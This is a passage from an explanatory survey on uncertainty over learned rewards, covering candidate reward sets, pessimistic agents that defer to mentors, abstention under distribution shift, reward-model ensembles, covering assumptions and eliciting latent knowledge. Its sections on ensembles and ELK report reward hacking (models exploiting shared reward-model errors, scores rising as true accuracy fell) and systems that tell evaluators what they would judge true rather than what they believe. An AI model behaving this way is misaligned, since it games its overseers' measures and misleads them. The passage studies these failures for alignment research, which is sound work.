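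For 95% coverage, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' estimates. With larger values of α, the guardrail also usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion.

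The limit on each step's risk mattered too. If every action had a 10% chance of an explosion, an agent would survive 25 steps only about 7% of the time. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 10%. The hidden list was always one of the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment measured the downside of caution but could not test what happens when the true list is not among them.

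### Confidence sequences for parameters

Statisticians use the same reasoning to build confidence sequences for numerical parameters. A confidence sequence is a series of sets, one after each observation, with a probability of at least 1−δ that every set contains the true parameter. Any single value of a continuous parameter has prior probability zero, so the method compares densities and keeps every value whose posterior density is at least δ times its prior density.

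Suppose the designers show people a successful and a failed clip from an ordinary level 100 times, and people prefer the successful clip 70 times. With a uniform prior on the true preference rate and δ = 0.05, the confidence sequence gives a set from about 54% to 83%. A standard 95% interval is narrower, at about 61% to 79%, but its guarantee holds only if the sample size is fixed in advance. The confidence sequence's guarantee holds even if the designers check the results after every answer and stop whenever they like.

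Suppose the reward again has weights w₁ for the coin and w₂ for the wall, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. On ordinary levels, the successful clip is better by w₁ + w₂, and the 100 answers put this sum between about 0.17 and 1.59. The confidence sequence would remain valid if later clips came from ledge levels, as long as the same weights governed people's choices there. But the preference between the coin and the wall depends on w₁ − w₂, which the answers so far do not limit.

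### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that uses a similar set, whose hypotheses are models of the world that predict observations and rewards. At each step, the agent adds models to the set, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action when every policy has a worst-case value of zero, and otherwise with a probability that depends on how much better the mentor might do.

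The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For an event E, imagine a copy of the true world in which all rewards are zero forever once E occurs. Until then, the copy predicts exactly what the true world does, so no data can count against it. If its prior is v, then

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/v.

With v = 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.99995, so the agent may ignore at most 0.00005 of the posterior, the same threshold as for the 1,000 candidates. The agent doesn't need a description of E, but its class of models must include the copy. On the ledge level, touching a coin away from the wall and reaching the wall without the coin would both be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably do neither without the mentor.

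Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Both are long-run results and don't bound how many questions the agent asks first. The ideal agent also takes too much computation to run, except with very simple models.

The true world must be in the agent's class of models, but that class can be enormous. One example class contains every model whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. An equally broad class of rewards would probably include R*, the intended reward. It would also include the functions that match R on ordinary levels but make the worst-case bound on the ledge level useless. A prior that favours simple functions would give these less weight, but data from ordinary levels would not reduce that weight further. A larger class is more likely to contain the truth, but its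 members also disagree about more unfamiliar situations.

### Acting where the candidates agree

A set containing R and R′ still permits some action, such as the detour to the wall and back to the coin. If a pit rules out the detour, the agent can ask. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a related rule for an AI that only makes predictions, under which the AI withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by a specified amount compared with abstaining. The posterior can include several interpretations of "harm".

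*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) bounds how often a learner has to ask for the correct label. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know" and then receive the label. An adversary may choose the situations, but the correct rule has to be among the learner's hypotheses. If there are finitely many hypotheses and no label errors, the learner can answer whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree and ask otherwise. Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most 999 questions with 1,000 hypotheses, and at most one with only R and R′.

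Structure can greatly reduce the number of questions. If the reward has weights w₁ and w₂, an ordinary success might show that w₁ + w₂ = 1. The learner would then recognise that it can't work out the value of a coin on a ledge, ask once, and know both weights. In general, a reward with d weights needs at most d questions if the labels are exact. But a learner that must never guess wrongly can need far more questions than a guessing learner makes mistakes. If a rule is met only when every feature in an unknown subset of n yes/no features is present, a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that may not can need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2). For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with roughly a million questions.

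### Abstaining without new labels

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that cannot ask for labels. The learner has labelled cases from an old distribution P and unlabelled cases from a new distribution Q, and it may refuse to classify some of the new cases. Q can be arbitrarily far from P, but one rule from the learner's class must label cases from both perfectly.

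Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h to the labelled cases.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on the old cases but disagrees on many of the new ones.
3. Reject every case on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new cases and still avoids rejection.

With n cases of each kind, a suitable choice is

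ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n,

where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm then rejects at most a share ε of cases from P, and at most 2ε of cases from Q are both accepted and wrong. For R and R′, d = 1. With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, these limits are 3.2% and 6.3%.

No such fixed limit applies to rejections on Q. The rejection rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by as much as the total variation distance between P and Q. If R and R′ disagree on 30% of the new screens and the rest look ordinary, Rejectron rejects that 30%. If they disagree on every new screen, it rejects everything. If they disagree on only 2%, which is below ε, it may accept all of those screens and mislabel them. The guarantee allows this, but it could be disastrous if moved coins are rare and the mistakes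 do serious harm.

This approach needs the unlabelled cases. In one test on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues found letters that a classifier got wrong and added thousands of nearly identical copies to the test data. SelectiveNet, which decides when to abstain using only its training data, accepted many of the copies and had an error rate of 77%. A simple version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which compared old and new cases, had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters. On a mixture of lower-case letters and unfamiliar capitals, SelectiveNet's error rate was only 0.8%.

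In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner accepts or rejects the new data as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, require that, with high probability, the learner has error at most ε on the new data if it accepts, and that it accepts if the input distribution has not changed. The simplest version also assumes that one rule in the class fits both distributions. A learner could meet both requirements and still reject a batch of mostly ordinary levels because some had moved coins. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, point out that earlier methods could reject everything after a tiny shift. They construct methods that accept shifts of about ε in total variation distance, for certain kinds of rules and training distributions.

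Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient method for deciding whether to reject a whole batch gives an efficient method for judging each case, and vice versa. A learner can split the inputs into regions, test each separately, and reject only those where nearly all the cases are new. Both tasks are therefore believed to be computationally hard, even for rules based on a weighted sum of features.

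An agent also has to decide when to stop during a sequence of actions. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a learner full demonstrations from one environment and recordings of the same expert in another that omit the expert's actions. The learner follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops when that policy first differs from any of a small set of others that also fit. In the coin game, the learner would follow the shared part of the route and stop where the paths to the ledge and the wall divide.

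The proof uses exchangeability only among policies that the method itself draws. If K comparison policies and one further policy all come from the same distribution, the further policy is the first to disagree, with no ties, at most 1/(K+1) of the time. For K = 19, this limit is 5%, however long the task is. For deterministic policies, the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. But the expert's policy must be one of those the learner considers, and the guarantee does not cover what happens after the agent stops, such as a fall if it stops halfway through a jump.

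### Realizability in place of exchangeability

All these guarantees hold even when new situations look nothing like the old ones, but they assume realizability, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner started with. For a set of rewards, this is the claim that the designers wanted to certify. If they judge that there is an 80% chance that their list contains the intended reward and a correct account of how people label it, a theorem's 95% guarantee supports only 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% confidence in the final set.

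A Bayesian learner's beliefs may never converge if the true theory has zero prior probability. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the true process produces two outcomes equally often, but the only two theories with positive priors give the first outcome probabilities of p and 1 − p. If p = 0.9 and the priors are equal, each observation changes the odds between the theories by a factor of 9, so seeing one outcome two more times than the other makes one theory 81 times as probable as the other. The more frequent outcome keeps changing, and the learner becomes almost certain of each theory infinitely often.

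In the more common case of independent draws from one distribution, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This divergence depends on which situations appear in the data. On ordinary levels, R′ with the correct rate of label errors has zero divergence from the truth.

Some guarantees still hold if a candidate is nearly right everywhere. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) describes an extension of "knows what it knows" learning in which some hypothesis is within Δ of the truth and answers can be wrong by slightly more than 2Δ. On the ledge level, R′ differs from R by 1, the full range of the reward, so the extension would give no useful limit on the error there. For selective learning, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule errs on at most a share η of both old and new cases, no learner can always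 keep both its error rate on new cases and its rejection rate on old ones below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%. In testable learning, the unavoidable error is proportional to λ, the lowest combined error in the domain adaptation bound.

Labels can sometimes reveal that the correct hypothesis is missing from the set. The learner of Li and colleagues eliminates every hypothesis that gets a label wrong, so if the labels are error-free and no hypotheses remain, none was correct. But it receives labels only when its hypotheses disagree. Suppose the designers omit R and include only "reach the right end" and "stand next to the tall wall". Both fit the ordinary levels, and under both the agent should run past the ledge. Because they agree, the agent would never request the label about the coin that could prove them both wrong.

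## Will the intended reward be among the candidates a learner can generate?

A learner that makes no queries about the coin fails because its designers left R off the list of candidate rewards. Designers who write the candidates by hand can include only the features they think of, so some researchers want the learner to generate the candidates itself.

In Armstrong's example of collapsed lungs and chest drains, the system generates a candidate for each feature and asks people which one they meant. It could also act on a conservative mix of the candidates. In the AXRP interview, he describes a benchmark that uses pictures of faces. In training, every smiling face carries the word "happy" and every non-smiling face carries the word "sad". When the system is then given smiling faces with the word "sad", it should produce one candidate for expressions and another for text.

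One conservative mix he mentions adds up the logarithms of the candidates' rewards. Suppose a system that learned from videos of happy people has two candidates, the number of happy people and the number of such videos, and can produce a combined total of 100. With x happy people, the mix is log x + log(100 − x), which is highest at x = 50. If the second candidate gave ten points per video, the best choice would still be x = 50, because a factor of ten adds the same constant to every option. Worst-case aggregation would shift the best choice to about 91 people and 9 videos. Under either method, the system puts some effort into videos that nobody wanted, but it would put all its effort into them if the number of happy people were not a candidate.

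### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, generate candidates with a neural network that has several outputs, called heads. Every head must give the correct labels on the old cases, but training discourages the heads from giving related answers on unlabelled new cases. The network minimises

errors on old cases + λ₁ × (mutual information between heads on new cases) + λ₂ × (imbalance in each head's answers),

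where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the researchers choose. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's, and it is zero if the answers are independent. Rewarding plain disagreement would work less well, because a head and its exact opposite disagree everywhere while relying on the same feature. The last term stops a head from giving every new case the same label.

Suppose the designers of the coin game have unlabelled screens from levels with moved coins. Ordinary successes make up 40% of the screens and ordinary failures another 40%. In 10% the character touches a coin away from the wall, and in the last 10% it stands at the wall without the coin. Two heads that both learn R′ have a mutual information of 0.69. If one learns R instead, this falls to 0.19, so training favours the pair that includes the intended reward. But any two heads also score 0.19 if they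 disagree on all the screens in the last two groups and each answer "success" on half of them. For example, one head might answer "success" on the brighter half. The formula doesn't favour R over such a rule, so the result depends on which features the network learns most easily.

In practice the network often learns useful ones. Lee and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training data appeared against water and every landbird against land. Unlabelled new photographs included the other combinations. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst:

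| Method, with two candidates each | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two independently trained networks | 34.8% |
| The same, choosing the better one with new labels | 36.0% |
| Two heads trained to give independent answers | 82.4% |

The second row shows that asking people helps little when none of the candidates is right. With good candidates, very few questions are enough. Four new labels gave better results than two other methods got with 128. In a task that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one label was enough to find the better head.

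The method did less well on a standard test with photographs of celebrities, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A competing method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but only 40.6% without them.

Diversity here depends on unlabelled cases in which the features do not occur together. Unlabelled screens from ordinary levels would not help, because R and R′ agree on all of them. The number of heads also matters, because two heads can't represent the coin, the right end and the wall separately. Lee and colleagues derive a bound on the number of labels needed to find the best head, but the bound does not establish that the best head is correct.

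### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Developers of language models often use ensembles instead. They train several reward models on the same kind of data and treat their scores as a range of estimates. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied why such models differ. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. For example, the largest ones averaged 71.4% on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model chose the best of 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds made different choices more than half the time.

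Bradley–Terry rewards are only relative, so the researchers had to give the models a common zero before combining their scores. To do this, they trained each model to keep the sum of the rewards in a pair close to zero.

Ensembles improved the results, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. When a single reward model picked the best of several summaries, its choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining seed and to 90% when their pretraining seeds differed. Using the lowest of the five scores, the method closest to worst-case aggregation, generally did worse than the alternatives.

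Reinforcement learning exposed errors that all members of the ensemble shared. An assistant trained for helpfulness began to write lists in about half of its answers, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Training for factual accuracy instead led to short summaries with few numbers. The ensemble prevented none of this because every member gave these outputs high scores.

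A more cautious rule for combining the scores cannot solve this problem. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several common rules from one formula,

effective reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each member's score. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. If eight of ten members score a response 1 and the other two score it 0, the mean is 0.8, the minimum is 0, and β = 0.2 gives about 0.32. If all ten score it 1, the formula gives 1 for every β. Subtracting a multiple of the variance, another common rule, also leaves the score at 1 because the variance is zero.

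Members can agree on a wrong answer because they share an architecture. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes networks that learned a curve that flattens with distance from a central point. Networks of this common type continue in roughly straight lines beyond their data, so at unseen distances all the members erred in the same direction and hardly disagreed. Networks built to depend only on distance were accurate at unseen angles, with an error of about 0.05. At unseen distances their error was 4.88, twice that of the ordinary networks, and the members' disagreement still did not reliably indicate the error.

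Mixing architectures helps, but not reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which four language models from different developers, including the one being trained, jointly judged answers to school mathematics problems. The trained model's accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' scores kept rising.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated errors limit an ensemble. If every member is equally accurate and every pair has error correlation η, then m members are worth only m/(1 + η(m−1)) independent ones. With η = 0.2, no ensemble is worth more than five. For members that are each right 84% of the time, the formula gives these accuracies:

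| Members | η = 0 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 95.2% | 90.2% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 98.6% | 92.0% |

The formula assumes that each member is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one. On ledge screens, members that have all learned R′ are more likely to give the wrong answer, so adding more of them makes the ensemble more confident in that answer.

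Developers also can't use pairwise correlations alone to work out the chance that every member fails. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a result to this effect. For example, suppose each of three judges fails half the time, and any two fail independently. The three judges never all fail together if the number of failures is always even, but they do a quarter of the time if it is always odd.

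*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result, proving a rate at which averaging reward models reduces the harm from their errors. It argues that if a learned reward is close to the true one on the original language model's responses, training on the learned reward also improves the true reward. But averaging removes only the part of the error that varies between the models being averaged.

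Random seeds provide one kind of coverage. Reward models trained in the same way are exchangeable, so for a response fixed in advance, the lowest of 19 scores is a 95% lower bound on the score from the next model. This bound does not apply to the intended reward, because the intended reward is not another draw from the training procedure. The probability that the heads in Lee and colleagues' method or Armstrong's generated candidates include the intended reward is unknown.

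### Covering as an assumption

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) state what their candidates must include and prove what follows when feedback comes from people who misunderstand what an AI system has done. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people watching a video thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the designers know what the viewers believed, they can treat the feedback as approval of grasping the ball.

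In this theory, the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. People's feedback applies the same weights to the features they believe are present. Suppose the weights are again w₁ for the coin and w₂ for the wall, and people rate an ordinary success at 1. They then see a clip in which the character takes the coin from the ledge, but overlook the coin and rate the clip at 0. A learner that assumes they saw everything would conclude that w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which is R′. A learner with a correct model of their beliefs would conclude nothing from the second clip. If people also gave 0 to a clip with the character at the wall and the coin plainly visible behind it, this learner could infer that w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1.

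Designers rarely know exactly what evaluators believe, so Lang and Forré introduce a weaker requirement called covering. A model of evaluators' beliefs covers the true model if, for every reward the true model allows, it contains a reward that gives the same values for all behaviour and the same feedback on everything evaluators see. A model is complete if feedback leaves only one possible assignment of values. If the designers' model is complete and covers the true model, every reward in it that fits the feedback gives the correct values.

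These two requirements are in tension. If people also care about the coin's height, a model with only two features doesn't cover their beliefs. Adding height may fix this, but it also gives the learner another weight to determine, so the same clips may no longer be enough. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

Completeness can fail because of a single blind spot. In one example, people rate computer code but never notice any security flaws in it. Their feedback fits a reward that gives points for such flaws just as well as it fits the intended one. They don't have to notice every flaw, but they must notice one in at least some of the code.

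Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a large AI model as a practical covering model, since simple combinations of these features often match human concepts. A second version of the model would imitate the evaluators' beliefs. Developers might get it from an earlier stage of training, or by instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator. They describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal. Their theorem assumes that covering holds exactly, and they leave a theory of approximate covering to future work. As with realizability, designers can state the assumption precisely, but they can't use the theorem to judge how likely it is to be true.

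### Extending a concept without people

The proposals so far rely on people to distinguish between the candidates. A learner might instead find the right extension of a concept on its own. Researchers have studied this possibility as part of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Developers can check its answers about the measurements but have no record of whether the sun shone. An honest system and one that gives whatever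 answers people would judge true can both get perfect scores in training.

An informal argument about ELK covers methods that also look inside the system. It concerns automated ontology identification, in which a program finds the part of a predictive model that corresponds to a human concept, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. The program learns from cases that people can judge with certainty. It must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and it must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people did not label.

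Even this small amount of generalisation could go a long way if the designers repeated it:

1. Label the cases that people can judge with certainty.
2. Use the identifier to obtain a rule for answering the question.
3. Add the new "yes" cases to the labelled set, since the first requirement makes them all correct.
4. Train another predictive model if necessary, and apply the identifier to the larger set.

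If the designers can always find a suitable predictive model while any case remains unsettled, the process can stop only when it reaches a rule that is right about every case, including cases where people would have to decide what their concept should mean.

Such decisions depend on what people value. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, and the owner, who has never heard of molecular handedness, considers the dog healthy. But the dog starves because it can't live on any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond in a vault is still a good diamond, and moving or rotating either the dog or the diamond does no harm. Mirror-imaging matters for the dog but not the diamond because people want different things from them, and labels for ordinary cases seem to contain nothing about this.

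To avoid extending a concept too far, the identifier would have to recognise that mirror-imaging goes too far for the dog but not for the diamond. The argument's proponents doubt that a finite set of easy cases could teach it this. They therefore suspect that no identifier can meet both requirements, but they looked for a formal proof and did not find one.

One objection is that a learner that has already drawn every valid conclusion from its data gains no information by repeatedly adding its own answers. But the repeated steps might be how the learner computes those conclusions. The disagreement is then about how much the original labels determine. The two-worlds argument shows that the labels can leave important cases open unless something else rules out the other worlds.

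Errors would also accumulate, because a realistic identifier would make mistakes and each mistake would become a label for the next round. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of reaching 100 rounds without one would be 37%. Designers could accept a case only when two identifiers agree, which would reduce a 1% error rate to 0.01% if the identifiers' errors were independent. But if both learned from the same labels and made the same mistakes, the rate would still be 1%. Defenders of the argument suggest giving the identifiers different sensors, such as a camera and a microphone, but their errors could still overlap.

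Even perfect repetition might never settle every case. Suppose an identifier can judge whether short essays are about astrology, and in each round it learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It keeps improving forever but never learns to judge a longer essay. A stronger requirement, that each round settle 10% of the remaining cases, would avoid this, leaving fewer than 1% after 44 rounds. But it is harder to believe that an identifier meeting this requirement exists.

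Critics also question the assumption that a suitable predictive model can always be found. The defenders accept that someone could reject this assumption, but they would be surprised to reach a point where a model could learn nothing useful about the remaining cases from any new prediction problem.

A method whose coverage guarantee has failure rate α doesn't ensure that every "yes" is correct, so its answers can't safely serve as new labels indefinitely. Even if every round had a valid 99% guarantee, the union bound would give no overall guarantee after 100 rounds.

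### When there is no single reward to cover

The ontology argument assumes that each question has a correct answer in every case. Armstrong does not think human values have a true essence to discover. In the AXRP interview, he gives the example of equality before the law, which is one successful way of extending people's many conflicting instincts about fairness. If people started again from the same instincts, they might arrive at a different principle that was also acceptable. Similarly, many people have never decided how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most of the answers they might settle on would avoid both a world without art and a world without people.

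If several rewards would be acceptable, coverage can mean that the candidate set contains at least one of them or that it contains all of them. The first is easier to achieve, but the worst-case bound is then only guaranteed to hold for the acceptable rewards in the set, and the resulting policy could be terrible according to one that the set leaves out. If the set contains all of them, the bound holds whichever one people would choose.

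A reply to the ontology argument suggests that an agent can often manage with a partial concept. An agent guarding a diamond can treat it as unclear whether the diamond would still be the same one after being taken apart atom by atom and reassembled, and choose a plan that keeps it in one piece. In the coin game, if a trap can cut the coin in half and the designers have no opinion on whether half a coin counts, the agent can avoid the question by taking another route to the coin.

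This works only if some good plan stays among clear cases and the agent can tell which cases are clear. The dog's owner would have called its health a clear case. A supporter of the partial-concept view might answer that the agent should accept only cases that follow from the examples under weak assumptions, but someone would still have to choose those assumptions.

Armstrong also hopes to combine the acceptable candidates conservatively. Most human values allow this because people care less about each further unit of something they already have a lot of. Directly opposed candidates are harder to combine. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines one candidate that always favours a high bank balance and another that favours a high balance only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Suppose the second candidate's reward is the negative of the first's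 past that length. A policy worth v under one is then worth −v under the other, so its worst-case value is −|v|. Worst-case aggregation would choose a policy worth 0 under both, which might mean doing nothing.

Armstrong would ignore the second candidate unless the person's behaviour suggested that their preference would flip. He compares it to "grue", a concept invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman in the 1950s. Something is grue if it is first examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses imply different colours for emeralds not examined before the date.

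Whether the definition of green mentions a date depends on which words a person starts with, so the lack of a date in our definition is not enough reason to prefer green. Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours, and somebody who grew up with grue and bleen would need a date to define green. Goodman's answer was that people should rely on predicates they have often used successfully in past predictions. This gives a reason to prefer green, but the reason depends on the history of human language as well as on the emeralds.

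Candidate sets need a similar preference. Grue-like rewards match R on ordinary levels and are as low as possible elsewhere, which makes the worst-case bound useless. Leaving them out can make the set useful, but its coverage then depends on the assumption that the intended reward uses natural concepts. That assumption does not rule out R′, because "reach the right end" is as natural as "get the coin".

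People and neural networks may also find different concepts natural. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues all learned to associate lists with helpfulness, although lists were about equally common among the answers people preferred and those they rejected. People can also be wrong about which changes matter. The dog's owner would find "healthy unless mirror-imaged" as contrived as grue. A learner with the same sense of what is natural would drop that candidate and would then have no warning that the dog would starve.
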